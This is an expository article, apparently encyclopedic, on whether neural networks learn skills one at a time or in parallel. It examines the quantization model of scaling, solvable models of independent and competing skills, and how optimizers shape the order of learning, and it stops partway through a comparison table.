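# Do neural networks learn skills in sequence or in parallel? The quantization model and emergent abilities

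## The quantization model and the question of order

The quantization model is a theory of how neural networks acquire knowledge and skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to reconcile two observations about language models. The models' average error falls smoothly and predictably as they grow, yet particular abilities can be missing from small models and present in large ones, with little in between. The researchers suggested that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, or quanta, and that the smooth curve averages over a very large number of small jumps. If so, an ability appears suddenly because the network has learned the quantum behind it. How well this explanation holds up depends largely on whether networks learn quanta one after another or learn many at once, gradually.

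### Loss, scale and emergence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and an updating rule called the optimizer changes the parameters slightly in a direction that should improve those predictions. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) by giving every possible token a probability. Cross-entropy loss measures how bad these predictions are. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Researchers usually save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can later test what each one could do.

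A scaling law describes how the average loss falls as a power law with model size, amount of data or number of training steps. This means that every tenfold increase in the number of parameters, for example, multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that these curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

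The same authors also described abilities that do not follow such a curve. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, models of the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, another family of language models, the improvement came at 68 billion. Nobody could have predicted either size from the performance of the smaller models.

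A quantum is a hypothesised unit inside a neural network, such as a stored fact or a small algorithm, that the network either has or lacks. A subtask is a part of the data that an experimenter marks out, such as all the three-digit sums. Whether a given subtask corresponds to one quantum is an open question. A skill is the capacity to do a subtask, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), with no assumption that skills come in discrete pieces. An ability is what a benchmark measures in a whole network, and it may draw on one quantum or on hundreds.

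### Three hypotheses and a power law

Michaud and colleagues built their model on three conjectures:

- Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of quanta. Each is either learned or not learned, and a model's performance depends only on which ones it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. An optimally trained network learns them in that order, so that scaling up simply means getting further down the list.
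- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency of a quantum is the share of training examples on which it helps prediction.

Write p_k for the use frequency of the quantum at position k in the list. The third conjecture then reads

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall off, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose also that each prediction relies on at most one quantum (the authors borrow the word "monogenic" from genetics for this case), and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its examples from b to a. A model with the first n quanta has loss a on the examples those quanta serve and loss b on all the rest:

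L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n an integral approximates the sum in the last bracket, and the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n upwards is n^(−α)/α. So the excess loss, meaning the part that more learning could still remove, is

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

which is a power law in the number of quanta learned. The result does not hang on a and b being the same for every quantum. When Michaud and colleagues let the starting loss depend on how rare the quantum is, they got the same power law with a logarithmic correction.

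Turning this into a law about parameters, data or steps requires an assumption about what limits n. For parameters, the assumption is that every quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, the assumption is that a network needs at least τ relevant examples to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples relevant to quantum k, so the last quantum with enough examples is at a position proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For training steps, the assumption is that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T × n^(α+1), which again gives the exponent α/(α+1).

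For example, if α = 1, the most common quantum helps on 61 per cent of examples, the next on 15 per cent, and the tenth on 0.6 per cent. A model with the first ten quanta lacks the relevant quantum on 5.8 per cent of examples, and a model with the first hundred lacks it on 0.6 per cent. Going from ten quanta to a hundred takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data or training steps, because the hundredth quantum is a hundred times rarer than the tenth.

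Loss falls slowly with model size on real language. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.083 on the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only 17 per cent. Taken at face value, this implies a very long tail of rare quanta. A model that had learned the first million would still lack the relevant quantum on roughly 30 per cent of tokens. If the quantization model is right about language, then most of the quanta that matter for further progress are very rare, and many have similar frequencies, which matters for whether their learning overlaps.

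The quantization model is still in use. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) re-derives both exponents and uses them to build a joint law for model size and the amount of unique text.

### The inference to emergent abilities

The quantization model suggests an explanation for emergent abilities. If a network either has a quantum or lacks it, an ability that depends on that one quantum should jump when the network learns it, while the average loss, which is spread over many other quanta, barely changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise argues that when frequencies are heavy-tailed and learning proceeds from common to rare, aggregate loss can be smooth while individual rare abilities appear suddenly.

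Michaud and colleagues were a little more careful. They expected performance on a task to rise sharply if the task depends on a single quantum or on several that are close together in the list, and gradually if the quanta are far apart. They also suggested that one might forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help prediction in the training text.

The simple version requires that the ability rest on one quantum and that the network learn that quantum within a short interval. If the network instead learns the skill gradually, alongside thousands of others, then there is no specific time at which it learns the quantum, and the steep rise in the ability must have another cause, perhaps the way several skills combine or how the benchmark scores answers. Michaud and colleagues called the idea that everything a model learns is discrete underneath "probably our riskiest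 assumption", and granted that it might be simpler to model scaling as a smooth process.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) develop the idea further in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They describe training as an ordered series of sudden acquisitions. The time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. They too say that it is unclear how far this extends to complex skills "that may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines".

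### What "one by one" could mean

"Networks learn skills one by one" can mean any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is about order, which is just a ranking of skills by when each is learned, for example when it passes the halfway mark. Almost any set of learning curves will produce such a ranking.

Skills are learned in sequence when one makes most of its progress before the next makes much, which is a stronger condition than being learned in a particular order. They are learned in parallel when many are partly complete at the same time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) offers a way to measure this. For a small fraction such as 5 per cent, a skill's emergent time is how long it takes to reach 5 per cent of full strength, and its saturation time is how long it then takes to get from 5 to 95 per cent.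 Training is "stage-like" if each skill's saturation time is shorter than the gap between its emergent time and the next skill's.

A single skill can also be learned abruptly or gradually, regardless of the other skills. Learning is abrupt if the progress falls within a short stretch of training, typically after a plateau where the loss on that subtask hardly changes, and gradual if the progress is spread over a long stretch. Both terms are relative to the length of the run, so a drop that takes a thousand steps is abrupt in a run of a million steps and gradual in a run of two thousand.

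Finally, a network may not learn one skill until it has learned another. The earlier skill may be a prerequisite, or the two may compete for the same updates, so that the rarer one makes no progress until the network has learned the more common one. The learning curves of a single run cannot show whether one skill depends on the other, since two skills with no influence on each other will still finish in some order. Testing this requires a second training run without the examples for the earlier skill, keeping everything else the same. If the network then learns the later skill at the same point in training, that skill did not depend on the earlier one. If it learns the later skill sooner, the two were competing, and if it learns it much later or not at all, the earlier skill was a prerequisite or at least helped.

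Skills can be learned strictly in sequence without any of them appearing suddenly. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the Domino model, in which every skill takes the same time t_0 to learn. Skill n stays at zero until time n × t_0, rises linearly for a period t_0, and is complete when skill n+1 begins. The skills never overlap, but each improves gradually, so a test midway through a skill's period would show it half learned.

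The opposite combination is just as easy to construct. Suppose the skills have no influence on each other and all start learning at step zero. Skill k takes T × k² steps (the α = 1 case again), with its loss on a plateau for the first four-fifths of that time and dropping during the last fifth. The first nine drops still come strictly one after another, but the tenth begins before the ninth has ended. By step 10,000 × T, eleven skills are in mid-drop at once. This happens because the gap between one finishing date and the next grows in proportion to k, while the length of a drop grows in proportion to k². Common skills can therefore look sequential and rare ones parallel within a single run, even though all the skills follow the same rule and their curves have the same shape. Experiments with a handful of skills of very different frequencies will tend to make learning look sequential.

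### A list in order, or many clocks at once

The original paper's derivation for training steps assumes that the network learns all the quanta in parallel. The second hypothesis says that quanta are learned in order, and the derivation of the loss counts the first n as learned and the rest as untouched, which can suggest that the network finishes one quantum before starting the next. But if quantum n needs T × n^(α+1) steps in total, and the network finishes learning it after T × n^(α+1) steps of training, then learning must have begun at the first step for every quantum. If the network learned the quanta strictly in turn, it would finish quantum n only after the sum of all the learning times up to n, which is larger and grows with a higher power of n.

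The literature has no settled name for this situation. Liu and colleagues draw the quanta model with learning time proportional to 1/p_k beside their own Domino model, and label the quanta model "parallel". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, study a simple network with essentially the same rule and call its learning "sequential". In their baseline case, the network has a separate channel for every feature of the data, and the progress of feature i is 1 − e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is proportional to the feature's frequency. They describe a travelling wavefront, with rare features effectively frozen until the network has learned the common ones.

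The wavefront is a fair description of the order, but by their own equation nothing is frozen. Every feature improves from the first step, fastest at the start, without a plateau and independently of the others. If frequencies fall as 1/k², then when the tenth feature is half learned, the fifth is 94 per cent learned and the twentieth 16 per cent, and twenty features are between 10 and 90 per cent. In the terms used here, this is parallel learning, because although the order is strict, the features overlap heavily and each is learned gradually without waiting for the others.

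Chen and colleagues also derive the scaling exponent for this baseline. When all features carry equal weight, it is α/(α+1) in the notation of the 2023 paper, the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived by assuming that each quantum is either learned or not. To see why, let s_k be the progress on skill k, and suppose the loss on its examples falls in proportion to s_k. The excess loss is then (b − a) times the sum of p_k × (1 − s_k). If s_k depends only on the product of frequency and time, the sum falls as t^(−α/(α+1)) for practically any curve that climbs from 0 to 1, including a sudden jump, a ramp and a slow exponential approach. The shape of the curve changes only the constant in front. A smooth scaling law with the predicted exponent is therefore evidence about the distribution of frequencies and the 1/p_k rule, but hardly any evidence that skills arrive in jumps.

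### Training time and model size

So far "order" has meant order in time, within one network. Most claims of emergence instead compare models of different sizes. In the plots of Wei and colleagues, each point is a separate model, and the horizontal axis is the computation used to train it or its number of parameters. The plots don't show how a skill develops while one network trains.

The model sizes tested can be far apart. On the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. PaLM, Google's language model, rose above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. If each quantum takes up a fixed amount of capacity, as the quantization model assumes, the larger network has room for nearly nine times as many quanta. A rise between two such sizes could reflect a single new quantum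 or thousands of skills that each improved somewhat.

In the 2023 model, the two kinds of order also have different causes. During training, a rare quantum comes late because it is learned slowly. Across sizes, a small network lacks the rare quanta because the common ones have used up its capacity, and longer training would not help. Every network may well learn its quanta in parallel, even if a comparison of finished networks by size shows quanta being added in strict order of frequency. Likewise, a sharp drop in one network's training curve does not imply a sharp threshold in size. In practice, the two causes mix. Michaud and colleagues concede that larger networks learn more from the same data, an effect their model leaves out, so a larger network may have an ability partly because it learned more in the same number of steps.

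Some evidence does connect the two axes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against training loss, so a small model late in training did about as well as a large model that had reached the same loss earlier. On four of the benchmarks, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

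This fits the quanta model well, because in that model the loss determines how many quanta a network has, however it acquired them. It gives some support for applying findings about training time to model size, at least among networks with the same data and architecture. It gives less support for a sudden jump in ability, because scores below the threshold rose gradually as the loss kept falling.

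The ranking of skills also seems to be similar across models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. They deliberately set aside how sharply accuracy rose and compared only the order in which models passed the threshold on each task. That order would look much the same whether the skills had risen one at a time or all together.

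## Theory: skills that learn independently

One way to find out how far skills overlap is to define a network whose skills cannot influence each other and solve its equations exactly. Any sequence that appears then comes only from differences in how fast the skills are learned. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* does this for multitask sparse parity, a synthetic task made up of many small subtasks. Each input contains a row of control bits, exactly one of which is on, and a row of random bits. The control bit that is on determines the subtask. The answer is the parity of a few of the random bits (whether an even or odd number are on), and each subtask uses different positions. The experimenter chooses how often each control bit is on, so the subtask frequencies can follow an exact power law.

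Unlike a real network, the solvable models start with a ready-made function g_k for every subtask. On examples of subtask k, g_k outputs +1 or −1 according to the correct parity, and on all other examples it outputs 0. Training only has to set the strength R_k with which the model uses each function. The target value of R_k is S, so R_k/S measures the skill on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

### One weight per skill

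In the linear version, the strength of skill k is a single weight w_k, and the output is the sum of w_k × g_k over all skills. Only one g_k is non-zero on any given example, so an example of subtask 7 changes w_7 and nothing else. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the average change is

dw_k/dT = η p_k (S − w_k)

where T is training time, η is the learning rate and p_k is the frequency of skill k. The distance still to go shrinks by the same proportion at every step, so a skill that starts at zero follows

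R_k(T)/S = 1 − e^(−ηp_kT)

This is the curve in Chen and colleagues' baseline case, where no skill has a plateau. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to reach any given level, but it starts at the same time.

Such a model still reproduces many of the apparent signs of discrete learning. Its scaling exponents for time, data and model size match those of the quantization model. It also produces jumps between finished networks, because a model with room for only the first N functions learns those N skills completely and none of the others. The only sign the linear model cannot produce is a delayed, sudden rise during training.

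### Two weights per skill

The multilinear model changes one thing. The strength of skill k is now a product of two weights, a_k × b_k, which stand for the two layers of a small network. Gradient descent gives

da_k/dT = η p_k b_k (S − a_k b_k)

db_k/dT = η p_k a_k (S − a_k b_k)

Each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other. Suppose that both start at 0.001 and the target is 1. Then a_k moves a thousand times more slowly than it would if b_k were 1, and the same goes for b_k. But any growth in a_k speeds up b_k, which speeds up a_k in turn. If the two start out equal, their product obeys

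dR_k/dT = 2ηp_k R_k (S − R_k)

which is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that multiply until they run out of food. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2ηp_kST))

At first the strength doubles at regular intervals. Starting from one millionth of the target, it takes about seventeen doublings to reach 10 per cent, and the loss on the subtask hardly changes for most of that time. The strength then rises steeply and levels off as the error approaches zero. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had derived the same curve for linear networks in 2014.

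The starting strength R_k(0) affects only the length of the plateau. By the formula, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/(2ηp_kS) steps, however small the initial weights are. Smaller initial weights make learning look more abrupt only because the plateau is longer.

### How many skills are in transit at once

The following calculation is not from the paper and uses only the S-curve above and the power law for the frequencies. Here, a skill counts as partly learned when it is between 10 and 90 per cent learned. Its progress depends only on x = 2ηp_kST. If the initial strength is 1 per cent of the target, a skill reaches 10 per cent at x = 2.4 and 90 per cent at x = 6.8. So at any moment, the skill just reaching 90 per cent is 2.83 times as frequent as the one just reaching 10 per cent. With α = 0.4, frequencies fall as k^(−1.4), so a factor of 2.83 in frequency corresponds to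 a factor of 2.83^(1/1.4), or about 2.1, in rank. If the skill at rank k is just reaching 90 per cent, the partly learned skills therefore extend to about rank 2.1k. When 100 skills are at least 90 per cent learned, about 110 more are partly learned.

The same steps give the other rows of this table, all for α = 0.4.

| Model and initial strength | Share of the time to 90% that a skill spends below 10% | Ranks in transit | Skills in transit when 100 are nearly complete |
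|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from zero | 5% | k to 9.1k | about 800 |
| Multilinear, 1% of target | 35% | k to 2.1k | about 110 |
| Multilinear, one millionth of target | 73% | k to 1.26k | about 26 |

Using two weights per skill greatly reduces the overlap, and smaller initial weights reduce it further. But in every row, the number of skills in transit grows in proportion to the number already learned. With an initial strength of one millionth, the second skill is only 0.04 per cent learned when the first reaches 90 per cent, so the two are clearly learned in sequence. The first overlap comes at the fifth skill, which passes 10 per cent just before the fourth reaches 90. By the thousandth skill, about 260 are in transit at once. Learning under the same equations therefore looks sequential for the first few skills and parallel in the long tail. A flatter power law increases the overlap somewhat.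 At the Pythia models' exponent of 0.083, the spans widen to 2.6k and 1.34k.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* states that training meets its criterion for being stage-like if the initial strength is small enough. This is true for any fixed number of skills but not for the whole tail, because the time the kth skill takes to climb grows as k^(α+1), while the gap between skills grows only as about k^α. With limits of 5 and 95 per cent and α = 0.4, an initial strength of one millionth of the target separates only the first two skills from their successors. Separating the first ten would require an initial strength below 10^(−19) of the target, and the first hundred would require one below 10^(−183), which is far too small for the commonly used 32-bit numbers. Strict staging is therefore a poor description of any network that follows these equations and has thousands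 of skills on a smooth power law.

Plots with a logarithmic time axis make this hard to notice. Every skill's curve has the same width on such an axis, so the hundredth skill's rise looks as abrupt as the first's, although it takes about 630 times as many steps. Common skills also take up most of the axis. The distance from the first skill to the fifth is the same as from the fifth to the 25th, or from the 25th to the 125th. A plot of the first five skills will therefore show well-separated curves and leave out the later ones, which crowd together.

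### When the feedback works

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the way layers speed each other up the "dynamical feedback principle" in *Position*, an essay that urges researchers to study models of this kind first. They use this principle to explain several phenomena besides emergence, but three of their points concern the order of learning.

S-curves also appear without the ready-made functions. A two-layer linear network, where each layer is a full matrix of weights, finds the useful combinations of inputs itself when trained from small weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, each combination follows its own S-curve, at a speed set by how strongly it correlates with the target. In the simplest of these models, a skill's learning speed is its target strength S_i times the average squared size of its input feature, so a rare skill with a large effect on the output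 can be learned before a common one with a small effect. The network learns skills one after another only if these products differ enough.

The feedback can also disappear. If a_k starts out large and b_k close to zero, then a_k barely changes during training, and the equation for the product reduces to

dR_k/dT ≈ η p_k a_k² (S − R_k)

This is the linear model again, with its exponential approach and no plateau. Nam and colleagues connect this case to the lazy regime, in which a network fits its data with very small changes to its weights. Initial weights that are large relative to the target have a similar effect. So the same architecture, trained on the same data, can learn its skills nearly in sequence or all at once, depending on its initial weights. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out the non-linear steps that give real networks their power, and that these steps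 may be needed to explain some phenomena.

There is some reason to expect the product structure in practical architectures too. A layer usually consists of interchangeable units, such as the neurons of a perceptron, the heads of an attention layer or the channels of a convolution, and swapping two of them leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Neural Quadratic Forms* to prove that, close to zero weights and under mild smoothness conditions, the output of any such layer depends on products of pairs of weights. The architecture determines only which pairs. If the features that the data define are also orthogonal, meaning that their effects on the output do not overlap across the data set, each one follows the independent S-curve. Otherwise, the features compete or cooperate.

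In their experiments, the quadratic approximation tracked perceptrons, convolutional layers and attention layers almost exactly when the initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but visibly departed from them at 0.2. The theory therefore applies when initial weights are small, which is also when plateaus are long. Ziyin and colleagues give the time at which feature k switches on as about ln(1/ε)/ζ_k, where ε is the initial scale and ζ_k is the feature's growth rate. They point out that the gap between any two features with different growth rates becomes infinite as ε goes to zero. This holds for each pair separately, but the gap grows only logarithmically. Reducing ε from one thousandth to one millionth only doubles it, while any number of other features could switch on within it.

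### Staggered jumps that add up to a power law

The solvable models assume that skills are separate. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a result about a network that has to find its skills and in which they could interfere. A "teacher" network defines the correct answers as a sum over P neurons,

f(x) = a_1 σ(v_1·x) + a_2 σ(v_2·x) + … + a_P σ(v_P·x)

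Each direction v_p in the input space plays the part of a skill, and a_p is its strength. A "student" network of m neurons, initially pointing in random directions, learns from examples. The theorem requires that:

- the inputs consist of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the teacher's directions are at right angles to each other;
- the function σ is even and has an information exponent above 2, which means roughly that a neuron pointing in nearly the wrong direction receives almost no signal about the right one;
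- P is at most a small power of d;
- the student's weights start out extremely small, the learning rate is small, and training uses every example only once.

Under these conditions, each skill the student has room for has its own transition time T_p. The student learns almost all of the skill in a window around T_p whose length, as a fraction of T_p, goes to zero as d grows. The loss curve is therefore close to a staircase, with a drop of a_p² at each transition. If the strengths fall as p^(−β), with β above 1/2, the transition times grow as p^β apart from logarithmic factors. The staircase then follows a power law in time with exponent (2β − 1)/β until the student runs out of neurons.

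Two mechanisms sharpen the transitions. Let u be the squared overlap between a student neuron's direction and its target, which goes from 0 to 1. When σ is a certain fourth-degree polynomial, u initially obeys

du/dt ≈ 8a_p u²

In the multilinear model, the growth rate was proportional to the strength, so each doubling took the same time. Here it is proportional to the square of the strength, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions has a squared overlap, u, of about 1/2,048 with any given target. Starting from that value, u does not reach 10 per cent until 99.5 per cent of the search time has passed. The second mechanism is that the neuron's size stays tiny until its direction is nearly right and then grows quickly, so the output and the loss hardly change during the search.

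This supports the idea that abrupt learning of single skills can underlie a smooth loss curve, and Ren and colleagues do not simply assume that the skills are independent. But to keep the steps separate, their proof takes d to be enormous compared with P. Neighbouring transition times differ by a fraction of only about β/p, which shrinks down the list as it did in the multilinear model, and each transition must be narrower than these gaps. For the student to recover all P directions, the theorem requires d to grow at least as fast as the 24th power of P. Such requirements are often much stricter than necessary. In a simulation with 1,024 skills in 2,048 dimensions, far outside the proven range, the loss still fell roughly as predicted, but a smooth total loss cannot show whether the individual steps stayed separate.

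The skills in the theorem also differ from quanta in that all P of them contribute to the answer on every input. None is rare, and they differ only in strength. A skill's share of the loss is a_p², but the student learns it at a speed proportional to a_p. If the loss shares fall as k^(−(α+1)), as in the quantization model, the exponent for training time is 2α/(α+1), twice the value that Michaud and colleagues derived. T_p also depends on chance, through how close the nearest available neuron is at the start, so the student can learn a slightly weaker skill before a stronger one.

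Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) studied the case where σ is quadratic in a companion paper, *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*. The signal is stronger in this case, and the equations for different directions no longer separate. They proved that the student still recovers the directions in sequence and that the loss still follows a power law, by bounding the linked equations between two simpler systems whose directions are independent. The steps again become sharp only in the limit of large d, and they sharpen slowly because the search phase lasts only about log d. Their simulation used d = 3,200. If each direction followed the multilinear S-curve from a starting strength of 1/d, with strengths that fall as 1/j, the directions partly learned at any one time would run from rank j to about 1.75j. At practical sizes, the sequence they proved in the limit may therefore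 well look like parallel learning.

These models all minimize squared error, whereas language models minimize cross-entropy. According to *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), a one-layer network with cross-entropy loss and a softmax (the function that turns raw scores into probabilities) can produce a power law in training time even if the data has no power law. The exponent is 1/3, and it arises because the network has to match probabilities concentrated on a few outcomes. Staggered skills are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a smooth scaling law. Loss curves for individual pieces of text are better evidence of staggered learning than the total loss, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fits S-curves to single tokens to look for it.

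### Why skills might separate in a real network

In the multilinear model, skills don't interact because each one is given its own function and its own pair of weights. An ordinary network must learn every g_k, and several subtasks may share the same hidden neurons. Even a single skill can have interacting parts. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* analyzes a network with three hidden neurons that learns one parity function of three bits. Each neuron's contribution follows something close to an S-curve, but the neurons affect each other, and one takes about twice as long as the other two. The skill as a whole therefore has a longer tail than the formula predicts. If this is typical, the counts of skills in transit given above are too low, because every skill spends longer nearly learned.

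The S-curves nevertheless describe a small trained network fairly well, and the paper offers a speculative explanation. If one skill is much more common than another, gradient descent changes the weights that help with the common skill much faster than those that help with the rare one. By the time the rare skill has grown enough to matter, the network has finished learning the common one, and the error on that skill no longer changes any weights. The network in effect solves one small problem after another, each with the same dynamics on a longer time scale, as if the skills had been separate from the start.

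Ren and colleagues proved a version of this argument for their setting. While all student neurons are tiny, they have almost no effect on each other's updates, so they can search at the same time. Once a neuron has found its direction, the network's output accounts for that skill and the remaining error no longer includes it, so the other neurons can't drift towards the same target. Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation, after a method that finds the components of a data table one at a time and subtracts each before looking for the next.

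Both arguments depend on gaps between the times at which skills are learned. In the proof, a neuron must finish moving towards one direction before its overlap with any other becomes large, so the transitions have to be very narrow. In the informal version, the common skill must be learned before the rare one matters. At α = 0.4 this is plausible for the first two skills, since one is 2.6 times as frequent as the other. But the hundredth and hundred-and-first differ in frequency by only 1.4 per cent, and under the multilinear model's equations they are learned at almost the same time. If they share neurons, the difference in speed will not keep their learning separate. They could still be independent for another reason, such as using different inputs or different parts of the network. The argument is therefore weakest for skills in the long tail, which under the quantization model make up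 most of what a large language model has left to learn.

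## Theory: skills that compete or depend on one another

In an ordinary network, skills share parameters, and every training step changes many skills at once. A common skill may delay a rare one by dominating the updates, and a complex skill may have to wait for a simpler one. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues describe such effects with three models, each a simplification of the one before. They wanted to explain what they call the Domino effect, which appeared in a small network trained on two parity tasks. The second task was ten times rarer than the first but took only about twice as long to learn, and the network improved quickly on it only after it had finished learning the first.

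### Three models of shared learning

The Geometry model treats the network's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each skill has its own direction in this space, and the skill's level s_i is the distance the point has moved along that direction since training began. The loss is

p_1(1 − s_1)² + p_2(1 − s_2)² + …

where p_i is the frequency of skill i. The directions are random. If there are at least as many parameters as skills, Liu and colleagues also make the directions perpendicular, so that moving along one leaves every other skill unchanged. Any influence of one skill on another must then come from the optimizer.

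The Resource model leaves out the parameters. Write u_i = 1 − s_i for the unlearned part of skill i. The strength of its remaining gradient is p_iu_i, and the network divides a limited learning capacity among the skills in proportion to these gradients:

du_i/dt = −η p_iu_i / (p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + N_0)

Here η sets the overall speed and N_0 represents wasted capacity. Liu and colleagues fitted N_0 to simulations of the Geometry model. They needed a larger N_0 for higher learning rates, noisier gradients and smaller batches, but the same value worked when they changed the number of skills or their frequencies.

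The Domino model, where each skill starts only when the previous one is complete, is a limiting case. If nothing is wasted and each skill is far more common than the next, p_1u_1 makes up almost the whole sum at first, so skill 1 improves at the full speed η while the others barely improve. Once skill 1 is complete, its gradient is zero and skill 2 improves at full speed. Every skill takes the same time to learn, 1/η, however rare it is.

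### How the optimizer makes skills compete

Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the skills and takes a step in proportion to the total. If the directions are perpendicular, each skill's share of the step moves only that skill, which gives

du_i/dt = −2p_iu_i

with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time. Apart from a constant, this is the linear model of independent skills again. The rare skill progresses exactly as it would if the common one did not exist.

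Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Where two skills require opposite changes to a parameter, the skill with the larger gradient determines the direction, and the parameter moves the wrong way for the other. If the skills have random directions and frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, a short calculation shows that the first update moves about 96 per cent of the parameters the way skill 1 requires, but only about 54 per cent the way skill 2 requires. At 50 per cent, skill 2 would make no progress. As skill 1 nears completion, its gradient shrinks and skill 2 starts to determine most of the signs.

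Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, lies between gradient descent and sign descent. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. If both averages cover only the latest step, the result is always plus or minus one, which is sign descent. By default, Adam averages the gradient over roughly ten steps and its size over roughly a thousand. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with two skills and 1,000 parameters, the ratio of the second skill's learning time to the first's grew in proportion to the imbalance under gradient descent and levelled off at 2 under sign descent. Under Adam, the ratio kept growing, but more slowly than the imbalance.

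Sign descent does not always produce a sequence, though. Liu and colleagues show this with the loss

x_1² + 0.1x_2² + 0.01x_3² + 0.001x_4²

where all four values start at 1. If each x is itself a parameter, sign descent moves all four at the same speed and they reach zero together, even though the first term weighs a thousand times as much as the last. Now rotate the coordinates, so that every parameter affects all four values equally, with different combinations of plus and minus. The first term then has the largest gradient on every parameter and determines every sign. The resulting step lies exactly along the direction of x_1, so the other three values do not change at all. By the arithmetic of this example, x_1 has to fall to about 11 per cent of its starting value, and its term of the loss to about 1 per cent, before the others can reverse a single sign. The second term then falls, followed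 by the third and the fourth. Gradient descent gives the same curves in both cases, because rotating the coordinates does not affect it.

Whether a network trained with an adaptive optimizer learns skills in sequence therefore depends on how the skills are arranged within it. Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a small network to output the squares of two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99 per cent of the examples. In nearly all of 100 runs, the second square took at least twice as long to learn as the first. When they split the network into two separate halves, one for each number, the two times were about equal in most runs. In the Domino model, learning n skills takes time proportional to n in a shared network and √n in a divided one, so the advantage of splitting should grow with the number of skills. But nobody knows how to divide a language model this way, because there is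 no list of its skills.

If there are more skills than parameters, the skills' directions in parameter space cannot all be perpendicular, and skills interfere under any optimizer. In simulations with ten parameters and up to 100 skills, some skills never improved, and others fell below their starting level because learning a more common skill moved the parameters the wrong way for them. A skill's learning curve can therefore rise and fall, which neither the Domino model nor a model of independent skills allows. Liu and colleagues conjecture that today's language models also have more skills than parameters.

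### The same path at different speeds

The Resource model looks sequential when one plots its skills against time. But it makes exactly the same prediction as gradient descent about how far one skill has progressed when another reaches a given level. To see this, divide the equation for each skill by p_iu_i:

(1/p_iu_i) × du_i/dt = −η / (p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + … + N_0)

The right-hand side is the same for every skill. The left-hand side is the rate of change of the logarithm of u_i^(1/p_i). All skills start at u = 1, so these logarithms start equal and stay equal, and for any two skills

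u_i^(1/p_i) = u_j^(1/p_j)

at all times. Liu and colleagues derived this conserved relation and found that it also held approximately in the Geometry model. Plain gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, satisfies it too. On the squared error it gives u_i = e^(−2p_it), so u_i^(1/p_i) is e^(−2t) for every skill. The Resource model is in effect gradient flow with a learning rate that rises as the total remaining gradient falls.

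For frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the relation is u_2 = u_1^(1/9). When skill 1 is 90 per cent learned, u_1 is 0.1 and u_2 is 0.77, so skill 2 is 23 per cent learned. The rule affects only the timing. The table gives the time skill 2 takes to reach 90 per cent, as a multiple of the time for skill 1.

| Rule | Skill 2 when skill 1 is at 90% | Ratio of times to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Resource model, no waste | 23% | 1.7 |
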